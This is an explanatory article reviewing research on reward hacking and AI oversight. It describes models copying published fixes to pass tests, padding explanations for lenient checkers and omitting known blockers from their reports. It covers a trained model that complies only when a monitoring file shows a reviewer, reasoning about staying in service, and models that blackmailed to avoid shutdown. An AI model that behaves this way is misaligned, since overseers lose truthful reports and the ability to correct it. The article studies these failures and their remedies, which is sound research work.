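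The Qwen Team then trained a model with and without a monitor that penalised attempts to use forbidden shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix. They evaluated both versions on three benchmarks. The table gives the averages, with the overall pass rate calculated by adding the other two columns.

| Training | Passed the tests | Passed without a flagged shortcut | Passed with a flagged shortcut |
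|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 68.8% | 40.2% | 28.6% |
| With the monitor | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.6% |

An overseer who looked only at test results would choose the model trained without the monitor, even though it solved a third fewer bugs without using a shortcut. During its training, the overall pass rate could keep rising while more and more of the passes relied on shortcuts. Late in training, the rate at which it passed without shortcuts fell sharply.

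A copied repair may be good code, so these agents weren't always producing work that only looked right. But copying made them look more skilled than they were, because a new bug has no published repair to copy. The 0.6% figure also depends on the monitor that supplied the penalties, so it would exclude any shortcuts the policy had learned to disguise. The Qwen Team tried to limit this by regularly reviewing new attempts and adding any unfamiliar shortcuts to the monitor's list.

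The Qwen Team's work on web pages is closer to the original question. They first had a language model judge each page from its source code and screenshots. These judges ranked eight AI models much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. When the team trained a policy against these static judges, it learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its scores. They then tried a judge that also saw what happened when a program clicked, scrolled and filled in forms on the page. Training against that judge gave better scores on test problems, and the code stayed about the same length.

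### Seven faulty checkers and an exact one

In the coding and web design experiments, the measure of true success is imperfect. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate true success exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action according to ten features, such as the agent's role and which tool it is using. A language model then has to explain the decision by naming the features that caused it. Because only 124,416 combinations of feature values are possible, a program can find every minimal set of features that is enough to determine the decision.

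The true score is based on

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal set, and R is the largest share of any one minimal set that the explanation covers. The score also includes penalties for being too long or giving the wrong decision. Suppose that three features determine a decision, and the model cites those three and five others. Then P = 3/8, R = 1 and F1 is about 0.55. But a checker that asks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision would give full marks, and citing every feature would always satisfy it.

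Arunkumar and colleagues built seven kinds of faulty checker. They estimated each checker's selection error, the chance that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each checker for 150 steps while the exact checker scored the same answers. Before this training, the model's true score was 0.731. Where the table gives two scores for one setting, they come from separate runs.

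| Checker | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Asks only whether the cited features are enough | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
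| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Confuses some related features | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

(The judge's selection error comes from a separate audit on the training tasks.)

The checker that tested only whether the citations were enough caused the clearest case of a model looking better while getting worse. On new rules, it gave the trained model 0.940 when the true score was 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations got slightly shorter, so an overseer checking length for signs of padding would have missed it.

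The checker that looked only at the decision failed differently. The model nearly always stated the decision correctly, so in 137 of 150 steps its answers all received the same score, and the training algorithm learns only from differences between scores. In effect, the reasons had no label. Irrelevant citations, by contrast, had a misleading label because they earned full marks, and the model learned to add more of them. Behaviour can still change when labels are missing, however. In a later run with this checker, the true score ended 0.094 below that of a model trained on the exact score, about the same shortfall as from rewarding padding.

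Some large errors did no harm. One checker with a missing rule gave a score of 0.619 at the end of training when the true score was 0.875, but it still ranked most pairs of explanations correctly. Random errors, however, do not always average out. Misreading each of ten features with a probability of 15% affects about 1 − 0.85^10 = 80% of answers, and 150 steps of training on those scores left the model worse than it was at the start.

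Arunkumar and colleagues found that the harm in their main experiment roughly followed

damage ≈ β · s · u.

Damage is how far the model's final true score falls below that of a model trained on the exact score, s is the selection error, and u is the share of steps that provide a learning signal. The constant β was 1.81 for checkers that tended to score too high and 0.77 for those that tended to score too low. The proposed explanation is that a checker that scores too high can reward a bad habit that the policy can learn, while one that scores too low mostly wastes good examples.

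The effect was smaller when they repeated the work with different software and models. The checker that rewarded padding did some damage in all ten new runs, but the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 originally. Only seven of the ten results were clearly distinguishable from zero. Generous checkers again seemed more harmful, by a factor of 3.2, but the interval ran from 1.0, which would mean no difference, to 10.5.

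The model also padded its explanations with irrelevant citations on real security policies it hadn't trained on. These explanations had the lowest precision of any version, tied with the model's starting point, but the highest F1 score, 0.779. Irrelevant citations lowered F1 only slightly on these policies, so the worst-trained model scored best on F1, even though F1 had revealed the problem in training.

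### Obstacles that GPT-6.2 didn't report

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a related problem in two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra for difficult projects and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work. Both scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

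According to the system card's summary, as relayed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the models knew about the obstacles they omitted. The omissions therefore differ from an honest failure to notice a problem and resemble the hidden CUDA failure, where the evaluator received a log with no sign of the error. A user who reads a report that doesn't mention the missing file may believe the work is complete.

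OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. This suggests that the models can often report an obstacle when told to, so at least part of the problem is a reporting habit that developers can easily change. But some omissions remain, and people who use the models outside Codex may have to add such instructions themselves.

The test results don't establish what caused the habit. Graders who preferred reports of trouble-free work could have taught it, as the theory would predict. Training for brevity could also have contributed, since OpenAI advertises both models as needing fewer output tokens. Press coverage went further than this evidence supports. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a headline in The New Stack that Astra is twice as likely to "hide" coding failures, and notes that the headline gives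 no point of comparison.

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, even when that differs from what the user wants. This is his impression, not a measurement. A model could behave this way without reasoning about graders, because rewarding padded explanations is enough to produce more padding.

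## Do models trained only while monitored behave the same when unmonitored?

A model that can tell whether it is being graded might behave well only when it is. Reinforcement learning gives developers little protection against this, because they can only reward behaviour that a person or program has observed. A model that always complies therefore gets the same reward as one that complies only when watched.

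The difference shows up in the compliance gap:

gap = P(complies | monitored) − P(complies | unmonitored).

The gap is a model's compliance rate in monitored episodes minus its rate in unmonitored ones. It is 0 for a model that always complies and 100 percentage points for a model that complies only when monitored. Training raises compliance in monitored episodes, but the reward doesn't depend on what the model does in unmonitored ones.

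The unmonitored episodes lack labels, and the labels on the monitored episodes may all be correct. The same was true for the watering robot. But the robot's reward model did not receive the monitor's state as an input, whereas a language model agent can often find out from its files or instructions whether it is being monitored.

### Running right instead of collecting the coin

Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. A policy remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In the standard example, from 2022, Langosco and others trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it earned a reward for collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. The reward was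 correct, but during training the agent had earned the same amount whether it was pursuing the coin or just running right.

The goal an agent learns depends partly on what stands out in its surroundings. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drive how the agents generalise.

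Developers can prevent the CoinRun failure by moving the coin around during training. Monitoring is harder to vary because they can't reward an episode that nobody observes. They can hide the monitor in some episodes and reward the model for complying in them, but this works only if the model treats those episodes as unmonitored.

### One reward, two sets of values

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, tested what happens when a model could learn either policy. They used Kimi K2.6, an open-weight language model, and gave it three jobs with a company rule that made it serve some users worse:

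- A sales assistant had to push every customer towards the paid Pro plan, although the free plan always suited them.
- A coding assistant had to skip an automatic error check for users on the free tier, instead of fixing the errors it found.
- A general assistant had to pass questions about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model.

In each job, a file in the model's workspace recorded whether a reviewer was watching. The document that set out the rule also included a warning that the company could take the assistant out of service if a review found a violation.

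The researchers compared two versions of the model. They trained one to value the total help it gives to all people over time, to treat rules as means to an end, and to understand how oversight works. It valued its own continued operation only because that would let it help more people later. The training included no instruction to act differently when unobserved. They trained the control version only to use the tools and read the monitoring file.

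The researchers then trained both versions with reinforcement learning on monitored episodes only, with four runs for each job. The reward favoured following the rule. They took their main measurements once monitored compliance had stopped improving, because a developer who can't see unmonitored behaviour might stop training at that point. The table gives the compliance gap in percentage points.

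| Job | Value-trained model, before | Value-trained model, after | Control, before | Control, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10 | 95 | 35 | 6 to 39 |
| Coding | 1 | 61 | 2 | No gap |
| Sensitive questions | 18 | 43 | 0 | No gap |

The value-trained model's average gap grew from 1–18 points to 43–95 points. Single runs varied a good deal, ranging from 26 to 71 points on the sensitive questions.

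Both versions received the same reward for the same behaviour, so the reward alone can't explain why they ended up so different. The difference must come from what the models valued before reinforcement learning, or at least from the training that gave them those values. The comparison can't separate these two explanations, because the value-trained model received far more additional training than the control. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a control trained on an equal amount of neutral text would settle the question.

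The control's two "no gap" entries are also weaker evidence than they look. In the coding job, the control rarely read the monitoring file, so it couldn't adjust its behaviour to monitoring. On the sensitive questions, it already followed the rule 96% of the time before training, whether or not it was monitored, so the reward had almost nothing to change. Sales is the fairest test, because the control did read the file there, and it followed the rule only some of the time.

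The control started the sales job with a much larger gap than the value-trained model, 35 points against 10, but finished with a much smaller one, averaging 22 points. The run that ended at 31 had stopped early, and its gap fell to 9 with further training. A model's gap before training was therefore a poor predictor of its gap afterwards.

The models' reasons for complying were a better guide to their unmonitored behaviour. Another language model read their written reasoning and classified the motives. In sales, 75% of the control's monitored compliance was classified as following the policy, a reason that applies equally without monitoring. For the value-trained model, 71% was classified as an attempt to stay in service so that it could keep helping people. In one episode, it wrote that if a reviewer caught it recommending the free plan, every future visitor would lose the assistant. It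 reasoned that with no reviewer, the free plan would simply help the customer.

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues call this benign scheming. Scheming means behaving as developers intend when observed and pursuing other goals when unobserved. It is benign because the model gives customers better advice by breaking the company's rule. Many people would prefer the unmonitored behaviour, but the same pattern would worry them if the rule protected someone.

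### How a reward can strengthen a reason

It may seem odd that training widened the gap when the reward gave the value-trained model nothing for having one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a formula that helps to explain it. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task and training favours those that score above average. A behaviour's weight, which determines how likely the model is to show it, then grows with each batch of training according to

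gain in log-weight = c · f · A,

where f is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, A is how far above average those attempts score, and c is a constant for the training recipe. A behaviour that is already common gains more than a rare one with the same reward.

Suppose that 7% of a model's attempts comply because a reviewer is present and 3% comply because a rule requires it. Both kinds earn the same reward, so let A = 2 for each, with c = 1. Their log-weights then rise by 0.07 × 2 = 0.14 and 0.03 × 2 = 0.06. Before this batch, complying because of the reviewer was 7/3 ≈ 2.3 times as common as complying because of the rule. After it, the ratio is 7/3 × e^0.08 ≈ 2.5, and further batches increase it. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar pattern as "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

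The value-trained model's reasoning changed in the direction this predicts. It reasoned about the consequences of oversight in 2% to 26% of monitored episodes before reinforcement learning, depending on the job, and in 92% to 100% afterwards.

But the formula treats each behaviour as separate. In a neural network, training that makes an action more likely in one situation usually makes it more likely in similar ones, which may be why some of the gaps closed when training continued. By step 18, the average gap on the sensitive questions had dropped to about 10 points, lower than before reinforcement learning began, and two of the four runs had no gap left. In the coding job, the gap fell from 62 points to 29 in one run but rose from 0 to 48 in another that had stopped very early. Only the sales gap held steady, at about 96 points.

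Whether reinforcement learning widens the gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour therefore depends on when training stops. More training on monitored episodes might eventually produce a model that always complies, but 20 steps are too few to tell. A developer would also struggle to know how long to continue, because monitored compliance looks much the same whether or not the gap is closing.

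### Where the gap carried over

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues tested each value-trained model on the two jobs it hadn't trained on, and all 24 combinations of model and job showed a gap well above the control's. The average gap ranged from 42 points for models trained on coding and tested on sales to 92 points for models trained on sales and tested on sensitive questions. The gap also persisted when the researchers changed how the models learned about the reviewer, for example from a log file or from a sentence in their instructions.

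All three jobs contain the same basic conflict between a company's rule and a user's interests, so this is transfer between similar situations. Another research group's test used a less similar task, in which the model summarises a spreadsheet that recommends replacing the model. Before reinforcement learning, the value-trained model left out or distorted the recommendation in 13% of trials, whereas the control and the original Kimi model never did. Afterwards the rate was between 4.5% and 11%. Reinforcement learning had made the model more sensitive to oversight in its three jobs, but it did not increase self-protective behaviour in this test.

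The researchers repeated the sales experiment on other open-weight models, with mixed results:

| Model | Gap before, in points | Gap after, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3 | 96 to 100 in three runs, 13 in the fourth |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 31 | 25 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 8 | Small |

The fourth Qwen3.8 run had stopped early and reached 87 points with more training. But the motive behind large gaps varied. In one of the two runs whose reasoning the researchers classified, about 80% of the compliance came from following the policy. A model still learning to follow a rule everywhere can go through a stage of following it mostly when watched, and a large gap at that stage isn't evidence of scheming.

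Mitrani Hadida and colleagues count Qwen3.5 as a partial replication, which is generous, because their main claim is that training makes the gap larger, and in Qwen3.5 training only failed to remove it. The effect did not replicate on the Nemotron models. Two of the smaller ones seldom read the monitoring file, and Nemotron-Ultra mostly complied because the policy required it. The researchers had tuned their training materials to work on Kimi, so the failures might be due as much to materials that don't suit other models as to any difference in how those models respond to reward.

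### When the grader wants something else

The sales model behaved differently when someone was watching. A model might also adapt its behaviour to what it thinks the watcher wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

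When the grader rewards what developers intend, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers according to which the grader prefers single quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If g is the rate of single quotation marks when the grader supposedly wants them, and d is the rate when the leadership does, the result is

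grader effect = g − d.

A positive result means the model follows the grader. To compare features whose usual rates differ, the researchers also calculated the difference in log-odds, ln(g / (1 − g)) − ln(d / (1 − d)).

Højmark and colleagues decided against stating the grader's preference in the prompt, though that would have been much simpler. The beliefs were false and often implausible, so a model would probably not accept them from a prompt. A capable model might also recognise the prompt as a test and do whatever it thinks the evaluator wants to see. In one example, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so it would have looked loyal to users while seeking reward.

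The documents had to describe both the grader's taste and the users' taste because models' beliefs about one affected their beliefs about the other. In early trials, models that read only about the grader's taste could infer that users shared it, so they might have been trying to please users. Making the two tastes conflict removes that explanation.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to snapshots from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. They also used it on a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but can finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

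| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late snapshot therefore broke its promise most often when it had learned that its developers favoured honesty but its grader did not.

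The late snapshot already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents, so that figure doesn't mean the documents persuaded an honest model to lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, cutting the rate to 9%. A developer who saw only the 9% would think the model honest, although its honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, showed the same contrast between the early and late snapshots.

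Tests with harmless coding preferences gave similar results. Across 14 coding tests, the late snapshots followed the grader's preference more than the early ones did, whether the rival authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Training made much less difference when the conflict was between two of those other authorities. This suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general. But the increase was uneven, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests.

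These snapshots came from a run meant to improve o3's capabilities, and none had received safety training. The figures show what this kind of training can produce before developers do anything to correct it. The o3 that OpenAI released may break promises at a different rate.

Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of other models that outside researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The cheating was unrelated to coding style, so the models seem to have learned something more general than tricks for passing tests. The result for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b also shows that a model can shift towards its grader's preferred style without being trained to cheat.

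To check their method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different known authority. The method identified the right authority for the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership. But on three of the four tests, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. If the method itself is biased towards the grader, it would overstate how much any single model favours its grader, but a constant bias could not explain why the effect grew between o3's early and late snapshots.

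The growth may not be typical of reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to reproduce the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. Olmo probably received much less of this training than o3 did, so the two results may be compatible.

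Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader's preferences but never told it that there was no grader, so their results don't directly show what a reward-seeking model does when unmonitored. They argue that nothing would tie its behaviour to the developers' intentions, because the approval it was pursuing would no longer exist. A model that wants approval for its own sake might carry on as if a grader were present, but one that wants approval only to stay in service, like the value-trained sales assistant, has no reason to seek it when nobody is checking.

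### Does more varied training help?

Varied training would help the CoinRun agent, because an agent that always runs right loses reward when the coin is placed elsewhere. It may not help against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly works out what each grader rewards will score well however many tasks developers add.

More varied training could even make the problem worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked it against several reinforcement learning setups. The framework predicts that, with total computation held fixed, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

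Training on more varied tasks can favour reward-seeking over tricks that work on only one task. Suppose developers have enough computation for 1,000 batches of training. A trick that works on only one task is reinforced in all 1,000 batches if they train on that task alone, but in only 10 if they split the batches evenly across 100 tasks. The habit of working out what the grader wants can be rewarded in all 1,000 either way. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training lets reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end even when it is very rare at the start.

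But doing what the developers intended also works on every task, provided that the graders reward it. Varied tasks favour general strategies over narrow tricks, but that doesn't show that reward-seeking will beat honest work. The outcome should depend on which is more common at the start, as with the reasons for complying in the sales job. It should also depend on how often the graders make mistakes, because each misleading label gives the reward-seeking model an advantage.

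### Teaching reasons instead of answers

If a model's values before reinforcement learning matter so much, developers could try to instil better ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this at Anthropic. In earlier research, Anthropic had tested AI models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

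Training Claude on good behaviour in dilemmas like those in the test improved its score on the test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement carried over better when they trained older Claude models to give thoughtful advice to people facing their own ethical dilemmas. These models' misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though they had never practised resisting a shutdown. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

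This fits the results from the sales job. A model that has learned only which answers to give in a recognisable kind of test has no reason to give them elsewhere, whereas a model that has learned why blackmail is wrong has a reason to avoid it that doesn't depend on the setting. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues based part of their training loosely on this work, but used it to produce a model that disobeyed when unwatched. Training a model to act on reasons can therefore widen or narrow the compliance gap, depending on the reasons. For example, a model taught that rules matter only for their consequences has less reason to obey an unmonitored rule than a model taught that people should be able to rely on its word.

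Anthropic's later assessment is less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because Lindsey's remark covers a wider range of attempts than the work by Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some training carries over to a test unlike its training data. Kutasov and colleagues also report continued improvements in other behaviours on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. But a capable model might recognise such tests, so good results on them are limited evidence of how it would behave if it believed nobody was watching.

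### From implanted values to ordinary training

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose their model's values because they expected these to lead to scheming, and they worded the users' requests in each job to get as many examples of benign scheming as possible before reinforcement learning began. The experiment therefore shows that this outcome can occur even when the reward doesn't favour it, but not how likely it is. The control is closer to an ordinary model, and in the sales job its unmonitored compliance mostly rose along with its monitored compliance. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues also cite Hopman and others, who found that unmodified frontier models rarely scheme unless their instructions encourage it.

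Højmark and colleagues defend the design by arguing that ordinary training could produce each of the values separately. The evidence is strongest for knowledge of oversight. They cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal state found signs that the model was aware of graders in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including episodes where the task didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

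A rule can also conflict with a model's own inclinations when no values have been implanted. Before reinforcement learning, the control followed the coding rule only 2% of the time while monitored, because it usually fixed the errors instead. There is less support for the idea that ordinary training would give a model a single overriding goal, such as maximising the help it gives to everyone over time. Without such a goal, a model has less reason to temporarily feign obedience to stay in service.

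Højmark and colleagues implanted beliefs in models to measure reward-seeking, not to cause it. The growth in reward-seeking came from OpenAI's own training run, so this is the more direct evidence about how AI companies train models. The method shows how a model would act if its grader and its developers disagreed, but not how often they disagree. If graders almost always reward what developers want, a reward-seeking model would rarely stand out during training, and developers would have few chances to correct it.

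Researchers may also find it harder to tell why a model complies. Scheming and a half-learned rule can each produce a large compliance gap, so Mitrani Hadida and colleagues needed the models' written reasoning to distinguish them. They have not yet checked their automatic classifiers against human judgments. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If such a model complied more often when watched, its written reasoning might not show whether it was scheming or had half-learned a rule.

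## Does showing the overseer more close the gap?

Overseers often reward hidden failures because they lack information, so the obvious remedy is to give them more. Extra sensors do this, though an AI may tamper with those too. Belief-aware learning and probes for tampering make better use of the information developers already have. Researchers have also tried asking for feedback later, investigating a few cases thoroughly, and giving the evaluator AI assistants. A method called MONA instead stops rewarding the AI for plans the overseer can't follow, without giving the overseer new information.

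### Waiting for the outcome

Suppose a customer asks a shopping chatbot for a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three models in stock has it. The chatbot can admit this or claim that two of them have it. If the customer rates the conversation before the television arrives, the false answer may well get the higher rating.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, attribute this to people having to predict how advice will turn out when they rate it on the spot, because the advice itself influences the prediction. The rating therefore reflects an apparent return, but here the part the evaluator can't see is the future. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. If the chatbot has made a customer 90% sure that a television is suitable, the customer expects a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Once they learn that it is unsuitable because it lacks 8K,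 the value is −1.

Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could harm people, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, and a language model works out whether the product meets the customer's needs before an evaluator says which of two conversations was better. The simulator's forecast should not depend on the conversation, or the chatbot could influence it too.

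In the main experiment, the chatbot could see a table of each product's features, while the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,200 when $900 would have been enough scored 0.75. Llama 3.1 70B was both evaluator and simulator in the main runs. The results table is for a smaller model, Llama 2 7B, and gives satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

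| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| On the spot | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings left customers very satisfied, though they would have been better off buying nothing. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots based on Llama 3 8B, half with each version. The participants chose from fixed questions and received prepared answers.

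| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would see no real difference between the two chatbots. However, the human study tested only the finished chatbots, which were trained on a language model's preferences, so it doesn't show how real people's judgments of simulated outcomes would work as training data.

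The benefit persisted with a worse simulator, with utility falling only from 0.18 to 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to lie, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says. This is right about lies, but the chatbot still influences what the customer buys. If the simulator wrongly predicts that one brand of television lasts ten years, a chatbot that steers customers to that brand will get good ratings every time, and running more simulations will repeat the error. The experiment with a worse simulator tested lower accuracy in general, not a consistent mistake that the chatbot could learn to exploit.

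Some consequences also come too late to appear in the simulation. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees N steps of the future, the part left out can change the comparison of two returns by at most

γ^(N+1) · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty, compared with a highest possible return of 10. A simulation that stops at delivery won't include a television's failure in its second year.

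A gap also remains when the decision is not to act, because the overseer doesn't see what acting would have led to. In the human study, people who bought nothing got no further information, so they would not have found out if the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Similarly, when a judge denies bail, no one sees what the defendant would have done if released.

### A few thorough labels among many cheap ones

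Developers who can't simulate an outcome may still be able to pay an expert to investigate. Thorough investigations are expensive, so developers have to decide how many to buy. Mallen and Belrose studied this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), using yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks. Correct labels cost a notional $1 each, and labels from a small language model, which were often wrong, cost $0.10 each. They trained Llama 3 8B on the cheap labels first and then on the correct ones.

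With $257 to spend, the best result was 77% accuracy, with about 90% of the labels cheap. The average label then costs

0.9 × $0.10 + 0.1 × $1 = $0.19,

so the budget buys about 1,350 labels. About 1,220 are cheap and cost $122, while about 135 are correct and cost $135. Although nine labels in ten are cheap, more than half the money goes on the correct ones. The same calculation for other budgets gives:

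| Budget | Best accuracy | Cheap labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 650 | 0 |
| $257 | 77% | about 1,220 | about 135 |
| $1,025 | 82% | about 420 | about 980 |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0 | about 4,100 |

(The counts are approximate because Mallen and Belrose round the share of cheap labels.)

The smallest budget buys too few correct labels to teach the task, and many cheap, flawed labels help more than a few correct ones. As the budget grows, the cheap labels eventually stop helping, and buying correct ones works better. Larger models need fewer labels. On a test of general knowledge, 256 correct examples were enough to bring out most of Llama 3 70B's knowledge, but they did not reliably do the same for the 8B version. This is encouraging for oversight, because a capable model might need only a modest number of expert investigations.

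For the coding assistant, a cheap label would come from reading the test report and a correct one from an expert who also searches the configuration files. One such investigation can reveal that a clean report hid a suppressed test, which gives the reward model its first evidence against "reward approved reports". But the investigation has to reach the right case. If the assistant suppresses tests in one job out of 1,000, the chance that 135 random investigations include at least one example is

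1 − 0.999^135 ≈ 13%.

Raising the chance to 95% would take about 3,000 investigations. A small model's random errors, spread across the whole dataset, are much easier to correct with a few good labels than a rare failure that all the cheap labels get wrong.

Mallen and Belrose also tested a way of choosing which examples to label correctly. After training on cheap labels, they bought correct labels for the examples where the model made its least certain predictions. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a difference within the margin of error. The method could work badly against hidden failures, because a model that has learned to predict success from clean reports will make a confident prediction when a test has been suppressed, and no expert would check that case. Developers would also need to investigate a random sample of the confident cases.

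### AI help when the judge can't see the evidence

AI assistants could extend thorough checking to many more cases, but the overseer then has to decide whether to believe them. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner, in the hope that each AI will expose the other's false claims.

The best-known test comes from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a science-fiction story, but the judge saw only a question about it, two possible answers and the debate. In a comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask questions. Accuracy was as follows:

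| Help for the judge | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that a model of the judge rated highest. AI judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive advisers. This matters because training on approval selects for persuasiveness. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), an earlier study with human advisers and judges found that many errors occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to point that evidence out.

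However, the debate gave the judges small pieces of evidence from the story that no debater could fake. A program checked every quotation against the text and marked the ones that matched, and the judges were told to trust only those. An overseer of the SmartVault would have no equivalent if the AI controlled the cameras.

Debate helps less when the judge can already see the evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that when no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge the question directly. Much of the benefit in the story experiment may therefore have come from finding the relevant passages, not from better reasoning about them.

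Debate is meant to help an overseer who cannot see the evidence, but it can also mislead them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories they had not read. One side argued that the real culprit was guilty and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to an early impression. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to establish the effect of any single trick.

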